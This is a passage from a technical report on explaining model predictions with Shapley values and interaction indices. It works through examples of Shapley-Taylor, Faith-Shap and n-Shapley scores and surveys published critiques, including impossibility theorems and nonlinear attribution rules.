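Its four terms at the same point are 4, 4, 4 and 3.5. The dividends, which measure what each group adds beyond its smaller subsets, show how different the models are.

| Group | Dividend under f | Dividend under h |
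|---|---|---|
| Each of {1}, {2} and {3} | 0 | 4 |
| {4} | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 12 | 0 |

Removing feature 1 lowers the prediction of f from 15.5 to 3.5, but that of h only to 11.5. Anyone who wants to change the prediction therefore needs to know whether the model is f or h.

The Banzhaf value does distinguish f from h, since it gives the first three features 3 each under f and 4 each under h. But f has the same Banzhaf values as an additive model with terms of 3, 3, 3 and 3.5. Every linear value gives some different games the same attributions, because a four-player game has 15 worths that can vary freely and a value assigns only four numbers.

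A score of 0 can also be misleading. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a feature can get 0 while taking part in several interactions of opposite signs. For example, in x1·x2 − x1·x3 at (1, 1, 1), feature 1 gets 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, but adding feature 1 raises the output by 1 when only feature 2 is present and lowers it by 1 when only feature 3 is present.

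These cases are common in practice. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) labelled each feature by comparing what it does on its own with what it does alongside the others. The labels include "standalone" for features that act the same way in both settings, "amplified" for those that the others strengthen, and "redundant" for those that the others replace. On eight real tabular datasets, 45–57% of the pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels.

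### Discrete derivatives

Interaction indices are built from the discrete derivatives that appeared in the consistency result for groups. For features i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, the derivative is

Δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

A positive number means the two features reinforce each other when T is present, and a negative one means they interfere with or duplicate each other.

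For larger groups the definition repeats the same step. The derivative of a group of three is the change in the derivative of any two members when the third joins, and it doesn't matter which member joins last. In the running example, features 1 and 2 have a derivative of 12 with feature 3 and 0 without it, so the derivative of the three is 12 − 0 = 12. In general, for a group S and a coalition T outside it,

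Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L), with the sum over all subsets L of S

This equals the sum of the dividends of S ∪ L over all subsets L of T, so it includes the dividend of S and also the effects that S produces together with members of T.

Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, warn against reading a derivative of 0 for a large group as a lack of interaction. It means only that the members have no simultaneous effect beyond those of the smaller groups. Suppose that each pair among three features has a dividend of 4 and no other group has any. The three features together are worth 12, the derivative of the triple is 12 − 4 − 4 − 4 = 0, and yet every pair interacts. (The Shapley values are again 4, 4 and 4.)

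Shapley values themselves consist largely of such derivatives. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, rewrite the value of feature i as its alone score plus a weighted sum of its pairwise derivatives:

φ_i = v({i}) + Σ Δ_ij v(T) / (n · C(n − 1, |T|)), with the sum over all other features j and all T without i and j

where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| of the n − 1 other features. In the running example the alone score of feature 1 is 0, so its entire 4 comes from interactions.

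Chang and colleagues use this formula to show how negative interactions can push down the score of an influential feature. In their example, eight features are either present (1) or absent (0), and the model is

max(x1, x2, x3, 4·x4) + max(6·x5, 6·x6, 6·x7, 7·x8)

Feature 8 can raise the output by 7 and feature 4 by only 4. But three other features can nearly replace feature 8, so its Shapley value is 10/4, below the 13/4 of feature 4. Chang and colleagues propose dropping all negative interactions from the sum, which gives feature 8 a score of 7 and feature 4 a score of 4. However, the eight scores then add up to 32, although the prediction is 11, and they are no longer linear in the worths. Reporting the negative interactions separately shows why feature 8 scores so low without changing the total.

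### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

A pair has one derivative for each coalition it could join, so an interaction index has to average them. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999), Grabisch and Roubens wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had considered interaction in cooperative game theory before. Fujimoto and colleagues later traced the idea to Guillermo Owen, whose index for pairs Murofushi and Soneda had rediscovered twenty years after he introduced it.

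Grabisch and Roubens start from linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom, under which any group of two or more that contains a dummy player scores 0. The score of a group S is then again a weighted sum of its derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the sets. They choose the weights with a recursive axiom. It requires the interaction of S to equal the interaction of S without player j when j is always present, minus the same quantity when j is always absent. This determines the scores of all groups from the scores of single players. If the single scores are Shapley values, the result is the Shapley interaction index. With n players, s members in S and t in the coalition T that they join, it is

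I(S) = Σ [t! · (n − s − t)! / (n − s + 1)!] · Δ_S v(T), with the sum over all T outside S

If the single scores are Banzhaf values, the result is the Banzhaf interaction index, a plain average:

I(S) = (1/2ⁿ⁻ˢ) · Σ Δ_S v(T), with the sum over all T outside S

For features 1 and 2 of the running example, the derivative is 12 at {3} and {3, 4}, and 0 at the other two coalitions. The Shapley weights of {3} and {3, 4} are 1/6 and 1/3, so the pair's Shapley index is 12 · (1/6 + 1/3) = 6. The Banzhaf index weights each of the four coalitions by 1/4 and is also 6. The Shapley index divides the dividend of a larger group R by |R| − s + 1, and the Banzhaf index by 2^(|R|−s).

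Critics have called the recursive axiom a technical condition made to produce a unique answer. Fujimoto and colleagues replace it with a requirement about partnerships, which are groups whose members add nothing to any outside coalition until all of them are present. A partnership acts like a single player, so its interaction score should equal the value it would get if its members were merged. Features 1 and 2 are a partnership because neither has any effect without the other. Merged, they have a Shapley value of 6, which equals their interaction score.

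This check also shows that the formula Gevaert and Saeys print for the Shapley interaction index is wrong. It gives features 1 and 2 a score of 8, which fails the partnership requirement. The formula is for a different index, which Marichal and Roubens introduced in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*.

Neither the Shapley nor the Banzhaf interaction index divides up the prediction. In the running example, the Shapley values of the single features already sum to 15.5. The three pairs add another 18, and the triple adds 12. Gevaert and Saeys consider this reasonable in economics, where only individuals receive payments and an interaction score is extra information about them. But they argue that in a model it makes sense to assign separate parts of the output to single features and to groups.

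### Dividing the prediction among groups

The scores can be treated as parts of the prediction only if they satisfy interaction efficiency, which requires the scores of all single features and groups up to some maximum size, called the order, to add up to v(N). Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) stress in *Faith-Shap* that the four axioms behind the Shapley value no longer determine a unique set of scores once groups are scored too.

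In the running example at order two, symmetry gives features 1, 2 and 3 a common score a and their three pairs a common score b. The only remaining condition is 3a + 3b = 12. The Shapley value is the solution a = 4 and b = 0, which reports no interaction. Each of the following indices adds a different requirement.

**Shapley-Taylor.** Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed this index in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). Their additional axiom, interaction distribution, says that when a single group produces everything, its subsets may share its worth only if they have the maximum size. At order two, a = 0 and b = 4. The index therefore gives every group below the maximum size its dividend. A group of the maximum size gets its average derivative over random orderings, measured when its first member arrives. Features 1 and 2 have a derivative of 12 if feature 3 comes before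 both, which happens in a third of the orderings, so the pair gets 4.

**Faith-Shap.** Tsai and colleagues extend the regression behind Kernel SHAP. They fit the worth of every coalition with a sum of scores for the features and groups inside it, and require an exact fit for the empty and the full coalition. Theirs is the only index from such a weighted fit that meets the four axioms. For features 1, 2 and 3, let a be the score of each feature and b the score of each pair. The fit predicts a for one feature alone and 2a + b for two, although the true worth is 0 in both cases. The exact fit for the full coalition requires b = 4 − a. The two cases have equal weights, so the fit minimises a² + (2a + b)² = a² + (a + 4)². The minimum is at a = −2, which gives each pair a score of 6.

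Bordt and von Luxburg's **n-Shapley values** use the Shapley interaction index for groups of the maximum size n and correct the scores of smaller groups so that all the scores add up to the right total. At order two, the correction subtracts half of each pair's score from each of its two members, so feature 1 gets 4 − (6 + 6)/2 = −2. Higher orders use further correction factors, which are the Bernoulli numbers.

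The table compares the indices at order two. Faith-Banzhaf, also by Tsai and colleagues, is the fit that weights all coalitions equally. It is the only index in their family of fits that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and a version of 2-efficiency for groups.

| Index | What sets it apart | Each of features 1–3 | Each pair of them | Feature 4 | Scores sum to 15.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
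| Shapley interaction | Recursive axiom, Shapley values for singles | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | No |
| Banzhaf interaction | Recursive axiom, Banzhaf values for singles | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | No |
| Shapley-Taylor | Interaction distribution | 0 | 4 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Faith-Shap | Best weighted fit, with efficiency | −2 | 6 | 3.5 | Yes |
| n-Shapley | Shapley interaction index for the largest groups, corrected singles | −2 | 6 | 3.5 | Yes |
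| Faith-Banzhaf | Best unweighted fit, with 2-efficiency | −3 | 6 | 3.5 | No |

The single features score −2 because the explanation stops at pairs, even though none of these features ever lowers the output. The effect of 12 belongs to all three features together, and an order-two explanation has no term for three features. It gives each pair 6, or 18 in total, so the single scores must sum to −6. If the order rises to three, the n-Shapley correction adds 12/6 = 2 to each single feature and subtracts 12/2 = 6 from each pair. The singles and pairs then score 0 and the triple scores 12, which are the dividends. A negative single score at a low order is therefore not evidence that the feature lowers the prediction.

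Faith-Shap allows such scores for the sake of accuracy. Over all sixteen coalitions of the running example, its mean squared error is 3, compared with 6 for Shapley-Taylor and 30 for Shapley values without interactions. Tsai and colleagues give an example where the difference matters more. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair reduces it by p through friction. For p = 0.2, the whole team is worth 11 − 0.2·55 = 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 that define the task. The Shapley-Taylor scores correctly reflect that one person alone achieves nothing, but this leaves only the pair scores to account for the payoffs of all larger teams.

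### Additive models and partial dependence

A generalised additive model, or GAM, is a sum of functions of one feature each, which an analyst can plot one at a time. A GAM of order n also allows functions of up to n features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that for a GAM of order n, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of that order all give the same scores, which are the components of the model in the canonical additive decomposition. They agree because each index gives a group its own dividend plus a weighted sum of the dividends of groups of more than n features, which are all zero in such a model.

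At order one, this result covers ordinary Shapley values. If a model has no interactions, a feature's SHAP scores follow that feature's own function, even if that function is nonlinear. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM without interactions on US census data and ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. The scores for one feature lay almost exactly on that feature's function in the model.

The theorem requires marginal removal, or conditional removal with independent features. With dependent features, conditional removal can create interactions that the model does not contain. Suppose the model is x1 + x2, the two features are always equal and have mean 0, and both inputs are 1. Knowing either feature reveals the other, so each feature alone has value 2, and the pair also has value 2. The dividend of the pair is then 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, although the model is additive.

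*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu and Meyer, 2022) connects the same components to partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output when one feature is held at a given value and the others vary as they do in the data. Under marginal removal, a feature's plot is its own component plus a constant, while its SHAP score is that component plus an equal share of every interaction the feature belongs to.

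A feature's partial dependence plot and a plot of its SHAP scores can look very different. If the model is x1·x2 and the features are independent with mean 0, the partial dependence plot of x1 is a flat line, while its SHAP score is x1·x2/2. A plot of SHAP scores against x1 shows a cloud of points because the scores also depend on x2. Reporting the interaction between x1 and x2 separately removes the scatter.

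Hiabu and Meyer also use the decomposition to edit models. They delete every component that involves a protected feature, such as sex, and show that this can reduce both direct and indirect bias. Calculating the decomposition exactly is feasible only for models built from functions of a few features.

### Too many groups and too many indices

A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and more than a million groups. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A full list is too long to read, so in practice analysts stop at pairs or triples. The indices then attribute the effects of larger groups to smaller ones, as in the running example.

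Stopping at a low order loses little information if few of the model's interactions involve many features, but models differ in this. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average size of the interacting groups in several kinds of classifier on four datasets. Additive models were nearly as accurate as the more complicated ones. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples, contained interactions among very many features, although they tended to be less accurate than the additive models. A short list of pairs would describe a nearest-neighbour classifier badly, but showing the neighbours can explain its prediction.

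Interactions among many features are also hard to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with functions that alternate between 0 and 1 like the squares of a checkerboard, so that the only interaction involves all the relevant features. Using up to a million samples to estimate the worths, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely, and small samples produced false effects in smaller groups of features.

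The indices also give different scores. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values coincide for a product of three features, but not for a product of four. If the four-feature product is worth 12, the order-two scores of each feature and each pair are −3 and 4 for n-Shapley values, −2.4 and 3.6 for Faith-Shap, and 0 and 2 for Shapley-Taylor. An analyst could draw quite different conclusions about the single features depending on the index used.

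This objection is less serious than it looks, because the three indices differ only in how they redistribute effects that involve more features than the chosen order allows. By the theorem on additive models, they agree once the order is high enough. An analyst can therefore raise the order by one and see whether the scores change. If they change a lot, interactions among more features are present, and the low-order scores need caution, whichever index produced them.

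### Whether one signed number is enough

A deeper objection is that even the correct score for a pair reveals too little about how its members interact. Oh compares an OR model, which returns 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1, with an AND model, which returns 1 only if both are. Suppose that each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, that removal is marginal, and that we are explaining OR at (1, 1) and AND at (1, 0). In both cases the pair's interaction is −1/4 and the Shapley value of feature 1 is 1/8. But in the OR model feature 2 makes feature 1 unnecessary, while in the AND model it prevents feature 1 from raising the output to 1.

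In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished these two mechanisms, while the labels identified them with an accuracy of 0.74–0.76. But the same decomposition also gives the dividend of feature 2, which distinguishes them because it is 1/4 in the OR case and −1/4 in the AND case. Oh also found that labels computed from Shapley interaction values together with the scores of the remaining features (0.88–0.91) were about as accurate overall as those from the new method (0.86–0.88). The example is therefore a reason to read a pair's score together with the scores of its members.

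Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that the problem is summarizing an interaction as a single signed number. They want to separate what a feature contributes in every context (uniqueness), what other features can replace (redundancy) and what appears only in combination (synergy). Their test case is a model that returns 1 if an odd number of three random binary inputs equal 1. Knowing all three inputs reduces the squared-error loss by 1/2, and knowing fewer does not reduce it. Aghilar and colleagues prove that the Shapley interaction index gives each pair a score of size 1/4, although no pair reduces the loss without the third input. They also state that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair 0 and so miss the synergy.

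The second half of this argument holds only if the maximum order is three or more, where the indices do capture the synergy by giving the triple a score of 1/2. At order two, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/6 and Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/4. Like the running example, the theorem thus shows that pair scores alone cannot represent a three-way effect. Aghilar and colleagues describe the result as an exact failure in one minimal case, not a universal impossibility.

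A better case for their position is a pair of features that is redundant in one context and synergistic in another. Suppose features 1 and 2 have a derivative of −1 when feature 3 is absent and +1 when it is present. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both average these to 0, even though the two features interact in both contexts. A list of pairs would miss this pattern, but an order-three explanation would recover it as a dividend of −1 for the pair and 2 for the triple.

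Aghilar and colleagues instead give each feature three numbers. Uniqueness is the feature's smallest reduction in loss over all contexts, redundancy is its alone score minus its uniqueness, and synergy is its largest reduction minus its alone score. In the test case these are 0, 0 and 1/2 for every input. The profile is easy to read, but it doesn't show which features interact, and each extreme can depend on a single unusual coalition. The minimum and maximum also make the profile nonlinear in the worths, so it falls outside the class of linear removal scores.

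### Uses in insurance, language models and medicine

In a model of medical insurance costs, Oh found that smoking has a large effect on its own and also interacts with the rest of the person's data. This interaction changes sign at a body-mass index of 30. A single score for smoking would combine the two effects, so an analyst could not tell how much of a customer's premium is due to smoking alone.

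Aghilar and colleagues applied their profiles to GPT-2, an early language model. The players were ten attention heads, which are components that move information between words. The heads came from a circuit that identifies which person a sentence refers to. The profiles separated heads that back each other up from pairs that work together. This matters when studying a model by switching off parts, because switching off one of two backups may change nothing.

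*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends n-Shapley values to models that predict how long patients survive. The method gives each feature or group of features a curve over time instead of a single number, and it accurately recovered the known interactions in simulations. The paper also applies it to cancer survival models on several real datasets, some of which combine different types of data.

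An interaction can depend on the scale of the output. The standard Cox model adds up the effects of features on the logarithm of the hazard, the momentary risk of death, and usually has no interactions on that scale. Langbein and colleagues prove that interactions appear when the same model is expressed as a hazard or as a probability of survival. For example, if two risk factors each double a hazard of 1, either one alone raises it by 1 but both together raise it by 3. The pair has an interaction of 1 on the hazard scale and 0 on the logarithmic scale.

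## The case against a game-theoretic justification

Interaction indices give more information than single scores, but they are still justified by cooperative game theory and its axioms. Several groups of researchers doubt this justification, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Some would keep efficiency and drop other axioms, some would drop linearity, and some would keep the Shapley value but apply it to a different game.

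### Axioms written for sharing money

Shapley's axioms suit partners who divide a profit and can object to an unfair share, which a feature such as a blood-pressure reading cannot do. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that the axioms do little to justify an explanation, because they govern only how a rule combines the worths of coalitions and not where those worths come from. They consider only efficiency essential, the axiom that requires the scores to sum to the quantity under study. They describe two large families of efficient rules that include the Shapley value.

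The Weber set consists of the random-order values from the discussion of the Shapley axioms. The analyst chooses a probability for each ordering of the players, and each player gets its expected marginal contribution. The Harsanyi set starts from dividends instead:

score of i = Σ λ_i(R) · d(R), with the sum over all sets R that contain i

The weights λ_i(R) are non-negative and add up to 1 over the members of R. Equal weights give the Shapley value.

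The Harsanyi set contains the Weber set. In any fixed ordering, the dividend of a coalition R appears when the last member of R enters, and that player gets all of it. A random-order value therefore gives player i a share λ_i(R) of that dividend, equal to the probability that i enters last among the members of R. Some sharing rules do not come from random orders. For example, a rule could give the dividend of {1, 2} to player 1, that of {2, 3} to player 2 and that of {1, 3} to player 3, but no ordering puts 1 after 2, 2 after 3 and 3 after 1.

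In the running example, f(x) = x1·x2·x3 + x4 at (2, 2, 3, 3.5) with a baseline of 0, both families assign 3.5 to feature 4 and allow any non-negative split of the remaining 12 among the other three features.

This freedom can be useful. Il Idrissi and colleagues take the model x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent, and add a third feature that the model ignores but that has correlation ρ with x1. The behaviour is the variance of the output, and removal is conditional. For ρ = 0.8, the Shapley values as shares of the total are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16, so the unused feature gets some of the credit. A rule called proportional marginal effects gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, because removing feature 3 from the full set doesn't reduce the explained variance. It gives these scores for every ρ strictly between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1, however, features 1 and 3 carry the same information, and any rule that treats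 equivalent features equally must give them 0.25 each. The scores would jump as ρ went from 0.999 to 1, which is awkward because analysts have to estimate correlations from data.

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that symmetry keeps the analyst from choosing scores that mislead the reader, even if fairness between features doesn't matter in itself. If feature 3 in the running example were an applicant's sex, a lender free to choose the weights could split the 12 between features 1 and 2 and report 0 for sex, and the scores would still add up to 15.5. Anyone who departs from equal weights needs a reason that others can check, such as a known causal order.

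Il Idrissi and colleagues themselves think the choice of weights matters less than the choice of game. They use the model x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with two correlated standard normal features and conditional removal. With a correlation of 0.5, the Shapley values at (1, 0) are 1.25 and −0.75. The score of −0.75 may seem odd, because feature 2 is at its average and both terms that contain it are 0. Every rule in the Weber and Harsanyi sets gives feature 2 a score between −1 and −0.5 in this game, so only a different game can move the score outside that range. The removal rule they prefer gives scores of 1 and 0.

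### Irrelevant features with non-zero scores

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines feature relevance in logical terms. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were dropped. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

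One of their classifiers has four features, each 0 or 1:

- If x3 = 0, the output is 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1.
- If x3 = 1 and x4 = 0, the output is x1.
- If x3 = 1 and x4 = 1, the output is x2.

At the point (0, 0, 1, 1) the output is 0. Fixing features 1 and 2 guarantees this output, and so does fixing features 2 and 4. These are the only minimal sufficient sets, so features 1, 2 and 4 are relevant and feature 3 is irrelevant.

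The worth of a coalition is the classifier's average output when its features keep their values and each of the other features is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average with no features fixed is 3/8, which cancels out of every marginal contribution. The table gives all sixteen averages.

| Fixed features | Average output | Average with feature 4 also fixed | Contribution of feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
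| None | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2, 3 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 4 is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0 because its contributions cancel at every coalition size. Feature 3 adds 1/8 to the empty coalition and to each single feature, 1/4 to {1, 4}, and nothing to the other coalitions. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/4 · 1/8 + 1/12 · (3/8 + 1/4) = 1/12, even though it is irrelevant. The Shapley values of features 1 and 2 are −1/8 and −1/3.

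Changing the weights does not help, because every semivalue gives feature 4 a score of 0, and every semivalue except leave-one-out gives feature 3 a positive score. Leave-one-out gives feature 3 a score of 0, but it also gives 0 to features 1 and 4.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an even smaller example. A model of two binary features returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns 1 − 6α if x2 = 0 and 1 + 2α if x2 = 1, for some α other than 0. At (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is α/2 − α/2 = 0, while feature 2 gets α. Since α can be any size, feature 2 can have an arbitrarily large score despite being irrelevant.

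Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for any even number of features from four upwards. They also construct classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. Their proofs give little information about how common these cases are. For four features, they show that at least 2 of the 65,536 possible functions have both faults. They call their lower bounds loose, but no count of this kind covers the classifiers that people train in practice.

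The natural reply is that the scores measure something else, namely how learning a feature's value changes the expected output. Learning that x3 = 1 raises the expected output from 3/8 to 1/2, because an output of 1 then no longer requires both x1 and x2 to be 1. A positive score for feature 3 correctly reflects this increase, even though x1 = x2 = 0 determines the output regardless of x3. The criticism still applies to many users of SHAP, who read a score of 0 as "no influence on this prediction".

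### Keeping the value and changing the game

Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) treated such examples as a reason to distrust Shapley values in explanation. In 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues argued that the problem is the game, not the Shapley value. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and lists properties that a better game should have.

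The simplest replacement gives a coalition a worth of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the four-feature classifier, a coalition is sufficient exactly when it contains feature 2 and at least one of features 1 and 4. This is the same game as the parliament at the start of the report, with feature 2 as the largest party, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for feature 2 and 1/6 each for features 1 and 4. Feature 3 is a null player and gets 0.

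That game gives all insufficient coalitions the same worth. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) distinguish among them by counting adversarial examples, which are inputs that get a different prediction after as few changes as possible. Fixing a feature excludes every adversarial example that requires changing it. A coalition's worth is the number of adversarial examples it excludes, divided by the number of minimal sets of features whose change can alter the prediction.

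The four-feature classifier has two such sets, {2} and {1, 4}, with one adversarial example each. Any coalition containing feature 2 excludes the first example, and any coalition containing feature 1 or 4 excludes the second.

| Game for the same prediction | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | −1/8 | −1/3 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Sufficient or not | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
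| Adversarial examples excluded | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

All three rows are Shapley values. The Banzhaf values are the same in the last game because no set has more than two members. Huang and colleagues prove that both values are 0 for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones.

The new game can be slow to compute because the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. On one dataset of vehicles with a boosted tree model, the method took hundreds of thousands of times as long as SHAP. It also assumes that features are independent. Its scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. For a classifier, they depend only on whether the predicted class changes, so an applicant who wants to know why their estimated risk is 30% and not 10% would still need the older game.

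### Guessing at nearby behaviour

People often use attributions to predict how a model's output would change if an input changed a little. A rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a scanner's watermark affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can be useless for such questions.

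Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means efficient, with the average output over a baseline distribution as the starting point. Linear has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the report: if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP with marginal removal and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

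- The baseline distribution includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The theorem applies when a user chooses between two hypotheses about the model near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls", from the scores alone. It states that the chance of correctly accepting the first hypothesis plus the chance of correctly accepting the second is at most 1, where each chance is the worst case over all models that fit that hypothesis. Tossing a coin also achieves 1, so no way of choosing from the scores can do better than a coin toss on this measure.

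One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the input be 0 and the baseline 2. The first model equals x between −1 and 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. The second model is the first with its sign reversed. Both return 0 at the input and at the baseline, so the feature scores 0 in both, even though the first model rises near the input and the second falls. Changing either model's output at x = 2 can give the feature any score without changing the model's behaviour near 0.

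Giving up completeness does not avoid the counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues, although they partly blame completeness for them. The counterexamples are additive models, in which every feature is a dummy player. The Banzhaf value, leave-one-out and every other semivalue give a dummy player the same score as the Shapley value, so the argument applies to all of them. Interaction indices don't avoid the counterexamples either, because an additive model has no interactions under marginal removal.

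Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets to see whether attribution methods do better on trained models than in the worst case. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the direction or the size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

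The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour the scores identify, or to changes small enough for the gradient to predict their effect. It also does not rule out learning a model's behaviour by running it on many nearby inputs. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms.

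The examples also suggest an answer in game-theoretic terms. In the one-feature case, the score of 0 correctly compares the input with the baseline, but the user wanted a comparison with nearby values, which is a different game. That game can be played twice, replacing the feature first with draws from just above its present value and then with draws from just below. The difference between the two leave-one-out scores shows which direction raises the output on average. A local game still leaves some questions open, because the output could swing up and down near the input and average out to no change.

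Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, use a much weaker standard than Bilodeau and colleagues. They call an explanation informative if, for large enough random samples of inputs, it has some chance of ruling out predictions that were possible before. They still prove that SHAP scores with marginal removal are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores at a point depend only on the model's overall average and on inputs that share at least one feature value with that point. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample while avoiding those inputs. The result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's own function.

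The scores become informative if the tree's depth has a known limit. This also holds for a boosted ensemble with a fixed number of shallow trees, because one large tree of limited depth can reproduce it. But "informative" is a weak requirement, and scores that meet it may still not let a user answer their own question.

### Blaming linearity

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem comes from linearity. Its argument concerns the null space, the set of games in which every player's Shapley value is 0. Because the Shapley value is linear, adding such a game to any other leaves all the scores unchanged. A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 free worths and only n scores, so the null space has 2ⁿ − 1 − n dimensions. That is 11 for four players and more than a million for twenty. In the example from the section on interactions,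 the running model and an additive model both have the scores 4, 4, 4 and 3.5, so the difference between their games lies in the null space.

Li and colleagues judge a ranking by its inclusion AUC, which they compute by adding players in order, best first, and summing the worths of the coalitions formed along the way. They prove that with three or more players, adding a game from the Shapley value's null space can change which rankings are best without changing any player's Shapley value. By random search, they also found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible, but in the sum of the two games, the Shapley ranking is the worst possible, scoring −30 while the best ranking scores 0.

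One nonlinear alternative is the least core. It looks for scores x_i that add up to v(N) and leave no coalition with much less than its worth. Formally, it minimises e ≥ 0 subject to

v(S) − Σ x_i ≤ e for every coalition S, with the sum over all i in S

If several solutions remain, the egalitarian least core selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the parliament with three, two and one seats, it gives the largest party 1 and the others 0, because any share for a smaller party would have to be taken from a coalition that can pass the bill without that party.

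Li and colleagues also propose p-norm attributions, which drop efficiency too. These fit a constant plus one score per player to the worths of all coalitions, minimising the sum of the absolute errors, each raised to the power p. Setting p = 2 gives ordinary least squares, which yields the Banzhaf value. Larger values of p penalise large errors more, and p = ∞ minimises the largest error. With three or more players, every p above 1 except 2 gives a nonlinear rule that still gives interchangeable players equal scores and dummy players what they add.

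The experiment compared six nonlinear rules with eleven semivalues on twelve datasets, using small boosted tree models and 100 predictions each. The table shows the average inclusion AUC on six of the datasets. The Beta Shapley column gives the best of ten settings, one of which is the Shapley value.

| Dataset | p = 5 | Best nonlinear rule | Banzhaf | Best Beta Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 2.48 | 2.59 | 1.85 | 1.44 |
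| jannis | 27.27 | 27.27 | 24.53 | 24.21 |
| FOTP | 33.50 | 33.68 | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| pendigits | 4.84 | 4.84 | 4.78 | 4.52 |
| credit | 3.29 | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.36 |
| spambase | 26.74 | 26.74 | 26.67 | 26.83 |

A nonlinear rule came first on ten of the twelve datasets, but its lead was under 2% on six of those. If the rule with p = 5 had been chosen in advance, it would have beaten all the semivalues on eight datasets. This is decent evidence that nonlinear rules can rank features better by this measure, which gives high scores only to orders that raise the output early.

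It is weaker evidence against linearity itself. Any continuous rule that turns 15 worths into four scores, linear or not, must give some different games the same scores. For example, two nonlinear rules, the egalitarian least core and the p = ∞ rule, both give 4, 4, 4 and 3.5 to the running model and to the additive model, so they fail to separate the two models, as the Shapley value does. Li and colleagues also say that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues exploits the null space that linearity creates. But the proof uses additive models, on which the nonlinear rules give the same scores as SHAP, so they have the same problem.

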